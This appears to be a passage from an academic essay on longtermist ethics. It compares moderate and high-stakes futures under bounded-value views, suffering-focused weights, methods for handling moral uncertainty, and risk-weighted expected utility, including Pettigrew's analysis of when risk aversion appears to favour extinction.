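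Under joint aggregation, the problem arises with gambles. If the net total is again −1,000, consider a gamble with a 50% chance of adding a trillion units of harm and a 50% chance of adding enough good to break even. Its expected value is about −0.5, so on this view one should take it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* tests the floor with "common-sense infernotopia", a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this future happen or build a powerful technology. The technology might end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts, or it might make the infernotopia ten times as large.

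If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, building the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%. The paper finds this at least fairly plausible. If there is a floor on how bad a future can be, the decision-maker should accept a much higher risk. If the original infernotopia is already 80% of the way to the floor, the larger one is only about 98% of the way there on the same curve, so an 82% chance of it would be acceptable. That seems reckless towards the additional victims. Although a utopia ten times the size doesn't seem nearly ten times as good, an infernotopia ten times the size does seem many times worse, and enlarging it further could always make it worse.

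Moorhouse and MacAskill use −10,000 as a stand-in for the worst feasible future if value has a ceiling but no floor. If the dystopia in the upside-focused option has that value, the option's expected value drops from 0.6 to about −999. The safety-focused option stays at 0.77, but only because its chance of dystopia is exactly zero. A chance of about 1 in 13,000 would reduce its expected value to about zero. Any real path to a moderate future probably carries some chance of dystopia, so this view favors whichever path has the lowest chance, and moderation helps only to the extent that it lowers that chance.

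The figure of −10,000 is unrealistically mild. If common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling on value, the worst use of all 10²² star systems is more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that human survival has negative expected value if the chance of that outcome is above about 1 in 10²². Risk aversion about value itself can support a similar case for extinction. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that human extinction might not reduce the danger if aliens would settle our part of the cosmos in our absence and would be more likely than humans to fill it with misery.

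Many people will see this as a reason to reject the view, but each part of it has intuitive support. A ceiling on value explains why common-sense utopia seems nearly ideal, and the lack of a floor explains why a larger hell seems proportionally worse. Anyone who uses the first intuition to defend the safe option has to explain why the second doesn't lead them to prefer extinction.

### Giving suffering more weight

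Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and they don't need a ceiling on value. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) describe a world that has 1.5 billion unhappy people and 1 billion happy ones. Forty years later, it has 2 billion unhappy people and 3 billion happy ones. Classical utilitarians think the world has improved, because the balance of happy over unhappy people has risen from minus half a billion to plus 1 billion. Strict negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, think it has become worse. Someone who gives each unhappy life four times the weight of a happy one thinks it is equally bad at both times.

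The weight given to suffering determines how much harm a mixed future can contain before it is worse than extinction. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the limit is reached when 25% of the population is unhappy, assuming that happy and unhappy lives are equally intense. If it counts 99 times as much, the limit is 1%. Beyond the limit, a larger future is worse in proportion to its size. People with suffering-focused views can therefore oppose a vast mixed future as well as a gamble on a perfect one. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, on some of these views, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a catastrophe however people divided the territory, and the only good outcome might be to leave most of the cosmos empty.

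These views also differ on whether the absence of sentient life is bad. Vinding (2022), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, recalls that he considered it tragic when he was a classical utilitarian. He thinks that whether it is bad, neutral or as good as anything can be significantly affects whether to push for larger or smaller future populations. If an empty galaxy is no loss, then the main argument for the upside-focused option, that a small future means missing out on good lives, fails.

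A negative utilitarian will prefer the safety-focused option to the upside-focused one because the latter has a 10% chance of dystopia. But this preference doesn't make them a supporter of moderate futures. Common-sense utopia still has a little suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian would prefer painless extinction.

A milder weighting may not change the ranking. On a linear view, the safe option ranks higher only if dystopia is more than about 6.5 times as bad as the best future is good, so counting suffering three times as much as happiness isn't enough.

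### How much happiness people require

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Three of the experiments examined how people weigh happiness against suffering. In the first, 474 Americans recruited online imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some constantly felt something like falling in love, and the rest something like torture. Participants stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The second experiment, with 356 participants, varied the intensity of both states on a scale from −100 to +100.

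In the third, with 278 participants, both states were mild, and the researchers stated that they were exactly equally intense. A person who had one hour of each would consider the combined experience neutral. Their analysis excluded four people who didn't accept this assumption.

| Happiness | Suffering | Average share of happy people required |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme, like falling in love | Extreme, like torture | 76% |
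| Extreme, on the scale | Extreme, on the scale | 72% |
| Mild, on the scale | Extreme, on the scale | 82% |
| Extreme, on the scale | Mild, on the scale | 62% |
| Mild, on the scale | Mild, on the scale | 65% |
| Mild, stated to be equally intense | Mild, stated to be equally intense | 62% |

The first answer implies that about three times as much happiness as suffering is needed, and the last implies about one and a half times as much. Both are well below the 6.5 that would reverse the linear ranking. An earlier pilot study found much stronger reluctance. Its 14 participants said how much intense pleasure for others would justify giving one person a minute of intense pain, and the lowest answer was 800 minutes of pleasure for another person. When asked how many people would have to enjoy one minute each, all but one said no number would be enough. But participants were deciding whether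 they would press a button to inflict the pain, and someone can refuse to do that and still think the resulting world better.

A classical utilitarian can accept most of these results. Torture is probably more intense than falling in love, so requiring more than one person in love for each person under torture is compatible with weighing equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally. When Caviola and colleagues made the intensities equal, the most common answer was 51%, almost exactly the classical answer, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. In another experiment, 157 participants judged how much better or worse adding one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person would make a world of a million neutral people. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference, the average answers were 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy person. The difference in strength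 between the two judgements was not statistically significant.

This reply explains only part of the asymmetry. The average at equal intensity was still above 60%, which Caviola and colleagues take as evidence that people also give suffering more moral weight. A common explanation is that one person's happiness can't compensate another person for suffering. The surveys give this little support, because the answers were nearly the same when participants considered happy and unhappy periods within each life (75% in the first experiment and 60% in the third). Participants in the third experiment required more happiness in a life than the person living it would. The classical utilitarian can reasonably ask why an outsider's standard should override that person's own.

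*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the world's total wellbeing becomes negative. That result depends on the rating at which a life stops being good, and on whether a ratio for love and torture also fits the milder ups and downs of ordinary life.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the public's views, on average, favor focusing on preventing futures with many miserable beings. A survey by the economist Spears gives this some support. In it, 69% of participants thought a smaller population of bad lives was better than a larger one, but only 35% thought a larger population of good lives was better than a smaller one. These answers resemble a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad.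 Caviola and colleagues caution that worries about overpopulation probably influenced the answers and that the survey described the larger population only as "many more" than 10 billion.

Classical utilitarians can also reply that the designers of future minds could make joy as intense as the worst human pain. A ratio that people chose with torture in mind would then overstate how much happiness a future needs. But the designers could also create pain far worse than any human has felt, and classical utilitarians would have to count that in full as well.

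## Choosing when moral views disagree

Uncertainty about which moral view is right favors common-sense utopia only under some assumptions about which views to take seriously and how to compare a gain on one view with a gain on another. Common-sense utopia looks like a hedge because it is nearly as good as the best feasible future on bounded views, and slightly better than extinction even on a linear view.

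### Averaging three views

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who divides her credence, or degree of belief, equally among three utilitarian views. One is linear, one has a ceiling and a floor on value, and one has a ceiling but no floor.

| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
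| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The most popular way to act under moral uncertainty is to treat it like uncertainty about the weather. One multiplies an option's score on each view by one's credence in that view, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. Common-sense utopia scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that guaranteeing it is therefore as good as a 54% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise, though their sum gives 53%.

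Either figure is below the 0.61 that common-sense utopia needs if dystopia has a value of −1. If all three views put the worst future at −1, the upside-focused option would win by 0.60 to 0.53. What rescues the safety-focused option is the −10,000, which brings the average value of the worst future down to about −3,334. If the dystopia in the upside-focused option is that future, the expected values are:

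- Safety-focused option: 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.533 = 0.53
- Upside-focused option: 0.7 + 0.1 × (−3,334) = −333

So the safe option wins by a huge margin, almost entirely because dystopia is extremely bad on one of the views, rather than because moderate futures score well. It would still win if the person had only about a 1 in 5,000 credence in that view and split the rest equally between the other two. If she ruled the view out altogether, common-sense utopia would average 0.40 and the upside-focused option would win by 0.60 to 0.41. Including or excluding a single view can therefore matter more than everything else in the calculation.

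### Putting the views on one scale

The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A view's values have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change its ranking of prospects. Giving extinction a value of 0 and the best future a value of 1 on every view assumes that the difference in value between those two outcomes is the same on all three. Other assumptions are possible, and they change the average's ranking of prospects.

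| What the views are assumed to share | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Variance, if all four futures are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Variance, if the worst future has a 1% chance and the others 33% each | 0.59 | 0.51 |
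| Points of agreement between pairs of views | 167 | 1,667 |

These figures come from the three-view table. Extinction is 0 in every row, but the units differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row can be compared.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods that fix the gap between two extreme outcomes, because the results depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this meant that the best feasible future was correspondingly better than it had seemed. If the value of that future is fixed at 1, every gain of a known size shrinks to less than a billionth of its former value. Someone choosing between two ordinary policies would then have to ignore the linear view almost entirely because of a discovery about distant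 galaxies.

Matching variances means stretching or shrinking each moral view's scale until its values have the same spread over a probability distribution of outcomes, which avoids tying the scale to the extremes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defends this as the best way to give equally credible views an "equal say". The paper compares it with matching the gap between each view's worst and best options. In its example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. Value on her utilitarian view is bounded at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. If the gaps match, telling one lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie is not allowed to lie to a murderer to save her family. Matching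 the extremes gives the absolutist view far too much influence because that view treats almost every option as either forbidden or permitted.

Their formal argument treats a view as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option's score. A view that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so a view's influence is measured by its distance from the nearest such view. With ordinary straight-line distance, giving views equal influence requires giving them equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to different methods, including equalizing the gap between each view's highest and lowest scores. But a separate argument about voting power also supports equal variance. It defines a view's voting power as how much a tiny increase in credence in that view would improve the person's decisions by the view's own standard.

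In the running example, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the options score nearly the same under equal variance, with the safe one slightly ahead. The order depends on the starting distribution, as the two variance rows in the table show. When the worst future is rare, it adds less to the variance of the view without a floor, so that view's scale shrinks less and dystopia counts as worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before any evidence. The scale then doesn't shift whenever she learns something, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what those probabilities are.

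A deeper objection is that fairness applies to people, not to theories. If more is at stake on one view than on another, shrinking the first view's scale misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving views equal say has any bearing on how they truly compare, and they defend the use of variance only against other statistical methods.

The pairwise method relies on finding things on which two views already agree. The linear view and the view without a floor both count additional suffering in full, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that these two views agree on how bad the worst future is. Setting its value at −10,000 on both raises the value of the best future on the linear view to 10,000 and that of common-sense utopia to 1. The two bounded views rank every gamble among positive futures alike, so the best future is worth 1 on both. Common-sense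 utopia now has nearly the same value on all three views (1, 0.8 and 0.8), while the best future is worth 10,000 times as much on the linear view as on the others. The upside-focused option wins by ten to one. If the remaining credence is split equally between the bounded views, this option wins whenever credence in the linear view is above about 8%.

This seems the most principled method, since it appeals to what the views are about, but the choice of where they agree can decide the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism, which values wellbeing per person. If the two agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision that affects population size, whereas average utilitarianism does if they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a way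 to resist the linear view's large stakes. Someone with a linear view who didn't know what the universe is like would most want influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours, so she might accept having little influence here.

Moorhouse and MacAskill still think that, under the more plausible methods of comparing moral views, the gap in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. The linear view would then have most of the influence over choices among futures better than extinction, and moral uncertainty would add little to the case for moderate futures.

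### Doing without a common scale

The simplest alternative is to act on the view one finds most credible, an approach called My Favourite Theory. It requires no comparison between views, but it does require a way to count them. Suppose a person has 34% credence in the linear view and 33% in each of the two bounded views. Her favourite theory recommends the upside-focused option, although she has 66% credence in views on which the safe option is better. If she instead counts the bounded views as two versions of one theory, that theory becomes her favourite and recommends the safe option, even though her credence in each view is unchanged.

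The approach also ignores how much is at stake according to the views it doesn't follow. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, adds that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every view the person has any credence in. He finds the same fault in variance matching.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament to which each moral view sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. This gives them all a reason to seek compromises, since even a small party would have some chance of winning. The parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, so an option with little support never wins by luck.

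In the running example, delegates for the two bounded views hold two thirds of the seats and prefer the safe option. If they refuse to negotiate, they expect a one-third chance of the upside-focused option, which delegates for the view without a floor would concede a great deal to avoid. Suppose somebody proposes a third option with a 30% chance of a near-best future, a 55% chance of common-sense utopia, a 15% chance of extinction and no chance of dystopia:

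| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |
| Expected lottery | 0.23 | 0.71 | −333 |
| Proposed compromise | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

All the delegates prefer the compromise to the lottery, so they have reason to vote for it. The compromise removes the risk of dystopia, the one outcome some delegates cannot tolerate, and keeps a substantial chance of a near-best future. However, its extinction risk is three times that of the safe option. A parliament can therefore choose a compromise that isn't the option most likely to lead to a moderate future.

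Parliaments have the defects of voting. With three equally large parties, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so the choice depends on which pair they vote on. Voting on each decision separately can also produce a series of results that every delegate likes less than some other series. Newberry and Ord note that a single vote on all of life's decisions would solve this second problem, but nobody could work out its result.

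### Bargaining between views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula by the mathematician John Nash. For each view *i*, let *uᵢ* be an option's score, *dᵢ* the score of the disagreement point (what happens if bargaining fails), and *pᵢ* the person's credence in the view. The best option is the one with the highest product:

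(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

Changing the units of one view multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the method needs no common scale.

Suppose a person has equal credence in a view that values only happiness and a view that values only knowledge. She can devote a stock of resources entirely to blissful minds, which scores 1 on the happiness view and 0 on the other, or entirely to research, which scores the reverse. She can also create a society of happy scholars that scores 0.7 on both. If disagreement means a score of 0 on each view, and credences are equal, we can simply multiply the scores:

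- Happy scholars: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- Half the resources for bliss and half for research: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Under bargaining, the person should choose the happy scholars, a moderate outcome on both views. In an example with the same numbers, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the middle option wins for any credence in the first view between 30% and 70%. But if the scholars scored only 0.4 on each view, the product of their scores would be 0.16, and the person should split the resources instead. With credences of 60% and 40%, and no good middle option, the split would be 60–40. Uncertainty about which view is right therefore supports a moderate future only if that future does well enough by the standards of each view. Otherwise it supports dividing the resources between the views and using each share according to that view.

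Averaging rarely recommends such a split. If the value each view assigns to a project is proportional to the resources the project receives, averaging gives everything to the project with the higher weighted score. Many people find splitting more natural. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. In the version of bargaining that Plant (2022) explores in *Wheeling and dealing*, representatives of each view first receive resources in proportion to the person's credence in that view, then bargain with each other.

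Nash's formula supports this intuition less than it seems to, because it treats a side-by-side mixture and a probability mixture as equivalent. A 60–40 split gets the same expected score as a lottery with a 60% chance of devoting everything to bliss and a 40% chance of devoting everything to research. But someone who wants to divide her donations between two causes would seldom be equally happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum.

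The disagreement point is a more serious problem, since there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including the lowest score that each view gives to any available option. If the person with three equally credible views uses this candidate and has only the two original options, bargaining recommends a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the safe option and a one-third chance of the upside-focused one. If the disagreement point is extinction instead, bargaining recommends the safe option for certain. On the view without a floor, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to the upside-focused option would be worse than extinction, so no bargain can include it.

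Keeping high-stakes views from dominating also has a drawback. The one-in-three chance would be the same if the worst future had a value of −10 instead of −10,000 on the view without a floor. When the disagreement point is the lowest available score, a threat of vast suffering gives a view no more bargaining power than a mild threat does.

Stakes can count again if the person bundles several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally unsure between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Bargaining over each decision separately leads to a fair coin toss for each, but bargaining over both together allows a deal in which she refuses to kill, which matters most on common-sense morality, and funds work on extinction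 risk, which matters most on total utilitarianism. The result of bargaining therefore depends on how she describes her situation, and no description is privileged. Averaging avoids this problem when the issues are independent.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank bargaining below at least one form of averaging. In the published version (2024), they leave open whether bargaining or averaging on matched scales is better.

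## Being averse to risk in value itself

Averaging and bargaining combine moral views differently, but both use expected value to score a prospect on each view. Some philosophers reject this use of expected value. They think a person can know exactly how good every future is and still reasonably accept a lower expected value in return for a higher guaranteed minimum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, so it would add nothing. The other would enjoy a second cup just as much as the first but wants to be sure of some coffee. People who value common-sense utopia at 0.8 because further galaxies add little are like the first drinker. Someone who thinks the best feasible future is twice as good as common-sense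 utopia, but wouldn't risk extinction for a 60% chance of it, is like the second.

### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule for the second attitude, risk-weighted expected utility (REU). One starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it in turn, giving less weight to improvements that are less likely:

*REU* = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

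Here *u*₁ is the value of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and so on, and *pᵢ* is the probability of doing at least as well as *uᵢ*. The risk function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

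Suppose that common-sense utopia has a value of 0.5 and that *r*(*p*) = *p*². The two options then score:

- Safety-focused option: 0 + 0.95² × 0.5 + 0.05² × 0.5 = 0.45
- Upside-focused option: −1 + 0.9² × 1 + 0.7² × 1 = 0.30

Expected value reverses the ranking, giving the safe option 0.50 and the other 0.60. Squaring raises the weight of dystopia from 10% to 19% and of extinction from 20% to 32%, and lowers the weight of the near-best future from 70% to 49%. With squaring, the safe option is better if common-sense utopia has a value above 0.33, compared with 0.61 under expected value.

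With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², a prospect's score is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. This equals the average minus half the expected gap between the draws, so a wide enough gap can outweigh any average. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin toss for a gain of 10 or a loss of 1 with a coin toss for a gain or loss of about a million. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but the first scores 1.75 and the second about −500,000.

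Even so, this degree of caution doesn't make the safe option better on a linear view, where common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing. The upside-focused option still scores 0.30, while the safe option scores less than 0.003. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, the safe option ranks higher only when *k* is about 3.4 or more, and the upside-focused option is then also worse than certain extinction.

### When caution favors extinction

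Suppose that if humanity survives, the future has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1. The average value of survival is 0.4. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², survival scores −1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02, slightly below the 0 of certain extinction.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, builds an argument on this effect. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life and considers four futures:

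| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes grow or shrink in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

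Now let *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵. Someone with this fairly moderate attitude would trade a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird for a guarantee of about 35. The long happy future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million. The long miserable one is a hundred times less likely, but its weight is nearly five times as large, at about 1 in 7 million. The Quiet End Foundation therefore ranks first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

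Pettigrew remains agnostic about the conclusion that people should donate to such a foundation. He expects many readers to take it as a refutation of the theory of value or the consequentialism behind it. They could also reject the risk-weighted rule.

A critic of the theory of value could say that art and science make a happy future better, while nothing in a miserable future makes it worse in the same way. Pettigrew finds that, at an exponent of 1.5, this would reverse his result if it made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. At 1.6, even making that future eight times as good isn't enough. He also doesn't think it helps to appeal to people's wish that humanity continue, because they want it to continue well.

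Raising the value of the middling future would matter more. Pettigrew's model sets it at a hundred-millionth of the value of the best future. If it were slightly more than ten times that, preventing extinction would be the better option at any exponent between 1 and 2, because nearly all the probability that the Happy Future Fund removes from extinction goes to the middling future.

So the same caution can support a moderate future or extinction, depending on how good the moderate future is. Suppose that part of the safety-focused option's chance of common-sense utopia were replaced with a chance of dystopia. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and common-sense utopia is worth 0.5, the option is better than extinction as long as the chance of dystopia is below about 17%. On a linear view, that chance must be below about 0.13%.

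Besides preventing or hastening extinction, donations could improve the future by making good futures more likely relative to bad ones. Pettigrew finds that if they also do this, the Happy Future Fund soon overtakes the Quiet End Foundation at an exponent of 1.5, even when both charities spend money this way. At an exponent of 2, the improvement has to be far greater.

### The Allais paradox and the independence condition

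A defender of expected value can doubt that a separate rule is needed. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who values common-sense utopia at 0.5 would give it up only for a 71% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill's method of gambles would therefore value common-sense utopia at 0.71, and dystopia at −2.4 instead of −1. With these values, ordinary expected value also favors the safe option, by 0.69 to 0.46, so the person's aversion to risk might just be a different opinion of how good or bad the futures are.

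The economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that this reply can't explain. People choose first between A and B, then between C and D:

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. The two pairs differ only in the first column, where both options in each pair pay the same amount. If $0 has no value, preferring A to B means that 11% of the value of $1 million exceeds 10% of the value of $5 million, and preferring D to C means the reverse, so no assignment of values fits both preferences.

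The risk-weighted rule can rank A above B and D above C. Let $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth 2, with *r*(*p*) = *p*². Then A scores 1 and B scores 0.99, while C scores 0.012 and D scores 0.02. An extra 1% chance of getting nothing matters more when the alternative is a guarantee.

Such preferences violate the independence condition, since changing a payoff that both options share reverses their ranking. Some defenders of expected utility reply that a full description of the outcomes should include the regret of winning nothing after turning down a certain million. That reply is plausible for lotteries but not for extinction, which would leave no one to feel regret.

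Violating independence also leads to trouble when choices come in sequence. Suppose that common-sense utopia is worth 0.32 and *r*(*p*) = *p*². There is a 10% chance that events decide humanity's fate before anyone can choose, with equal chances of a near-best future and extinction. Otherwise, humanity will choose between common-sense utopia and the gamble that set the 0.61 threshold (72% near-best future, 17% extinction, 11% dystopia). Together, these stages give exactly the original two options:

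| | Common-sense utopia | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in advance | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Choosing after the first stage | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The person plans in advance to gamble, but when the time comes she prefers common-sense utopia. If she can foresee this, she would rather commit herself now than wait and learn for free how the first stage turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories that reject independence. Another worry is that such theories can lead people to turn down free information.

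She could avoid the inconsistency by keeping to her plan. But she would then have to choose the gamble when she thinks common-sense utopia is better and no other outcome is still possible. That is hard to ask of one person, and harder to ask of later generations, who never made the plan. Critics have also questioned how the rule handles the Allais preferences and Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) responds to these critics.

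In this example, the reversal happens only if common-sense utopia has a value between about 0.31 and 0.33, so the inconsistency would rarely change which option the person chooses.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Another group of objections, discussed in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* (Wilkinson 2022), treats each decision as one in the very long sequence of risks a person takes over a lifetime. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many independent gambles, so a cautious person who considers the whole sequence has much less reason to turn down a favorable gamble. This reasoning is little help with a choice that leads to lock-in, since humanity would make that choice only once.

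The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that uncertainty about the rest of the universe can have a similar effect on a single choice. Suppose that the value of everything humanity can't affect follows a bell curve and is independent of what humanity does. A person who cares about total value should then apply the rule to the sum of that background and humanity's own future. If the background is very uncertain, humanity's gamble adds little to the overall spread. With common-sense utopia again worth 0.5 and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the two options add the following to the score of the background:

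| Standard deviation of the background | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The case for caution disappears once the uncertainty about the rest of the universe is roughly as large as the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10, the 70–30 gamble that scored −0.02 adds 0.38, so survival is again better than extinction.

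Tarsney's result is more general than this illustration. If very good and very bad backgrounds are likely enough, an option with a higher average can stochastically dominate a safer one once the background is included. Every risk-weighted rule whose risk function keeps rising then ranks the two options the same way expected value does. The result doesn't extend to options whose advantage depends on a sufficiently tiny chance of an enormous gain.

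This is a serious challenge to arguing for a moderate future from risk aversion about total value, since the universe is probably vast and nobody knows how much good or harm it contains. But the challenge depends on the background value being independent of how humanity's gamble turns out. If other civilisations tend to fail for the same reasons as humanity, the background will be worse in the cases where humanity's gamble fails, and the argument for caution regains some of its force. Someone who cares only about humanity's own future can also ignore the background, but may then rank a stochastically dominated prospect first, as can happen with ceilings on the difference humanity makes.

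### Making a difference and unknown odds

Individual donors often want to avoid making no difference. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Evie, who has $1,000 to donate. She thinks reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but there may be only a one in a trillion trillion chance that her money prevents extinction. She is tempted to fund a health charity instead, which will probably do a modest amount of good.

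Risk aversion about the world's total value doesn't obviously support that choice. Humanity already faces some risk of extinction, and lowering it might make the world's prospects less risky. Evie's reluctance makes sense only if she is averse to risk in the difference she herself makes.

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude is not true benevolence, because groups of people who have it can predictably make things worse. In their example, Rio and Renzo each choose between saving two lives for certain, with a small harm as a side effect, and a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If the harm is small enough, a person who is averse to risk in their own impact prefers the certain option. If both choose it, they save four lives and cause the harm twice, whereas they would have saved four lives with no harm if both had gambled.

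Countries or companies that each avoid risk in their own contribution to the long-run future could make the same mistake. But that isn't a reason to take gambles that tend to fail together, as they would if a single technology could cause extinction everywhere.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, is another reason people give for caution. If one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both preferences.

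One rule for such cases is to calculate an option's expected value under every plausible set of probabilities, then take a weighted average of the lowest and highest results. Suppose the upside-focused option has between a 50% and 90% chance of a near-best future, with the remaining probability split two to one between extinction and dystopia. Its expected value is then between 0.33 and 0.87. If the safe option's expected value is known to be 0.50, the safe option ranks higher when the lowest result gets more than about 69% of the weight.

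However, nobody has observed a civilisation follow either path, so the safe option's probabilities are uncertain too. Greaves and colleagues similarly argue that it is already extremely unclear how much extinction risk humanity faces, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce this risk makes the world's prospects more ambiguous. Ambiguity aversion supports a moderate future only if we have better evidence about where it leads than about where the high-stakes gamble leads.

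### Whose attitude to risk should decide

If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, someone choosing for everyone has to decide which one to use. Pettigrew describes eight roped climbers below a dangerous section of a mountain. If the leader falls, everyone will be badly injured. She can't consult the others, but she knows that all eight agree on the odds and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Five would accept the risk and three wouldn't. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

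Buchak's Risk Principle is stricter. It requires anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Buchak argues in *Weighing the risks of climate change* that climate policy should therefore give more weight to worse outcomes, though still some to better ones.

Pettigrew thinks that a one-in-a-million chance that someone would object shouldn't settle the matter. A government can build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous. He proposes averaging the risk attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious, but only when the choice might cause harm, as the upside-focused option could. Since most people are risk averse, he concludes that even a donor who isn't may have to choose as if they were, and so perhaps favor extinction.

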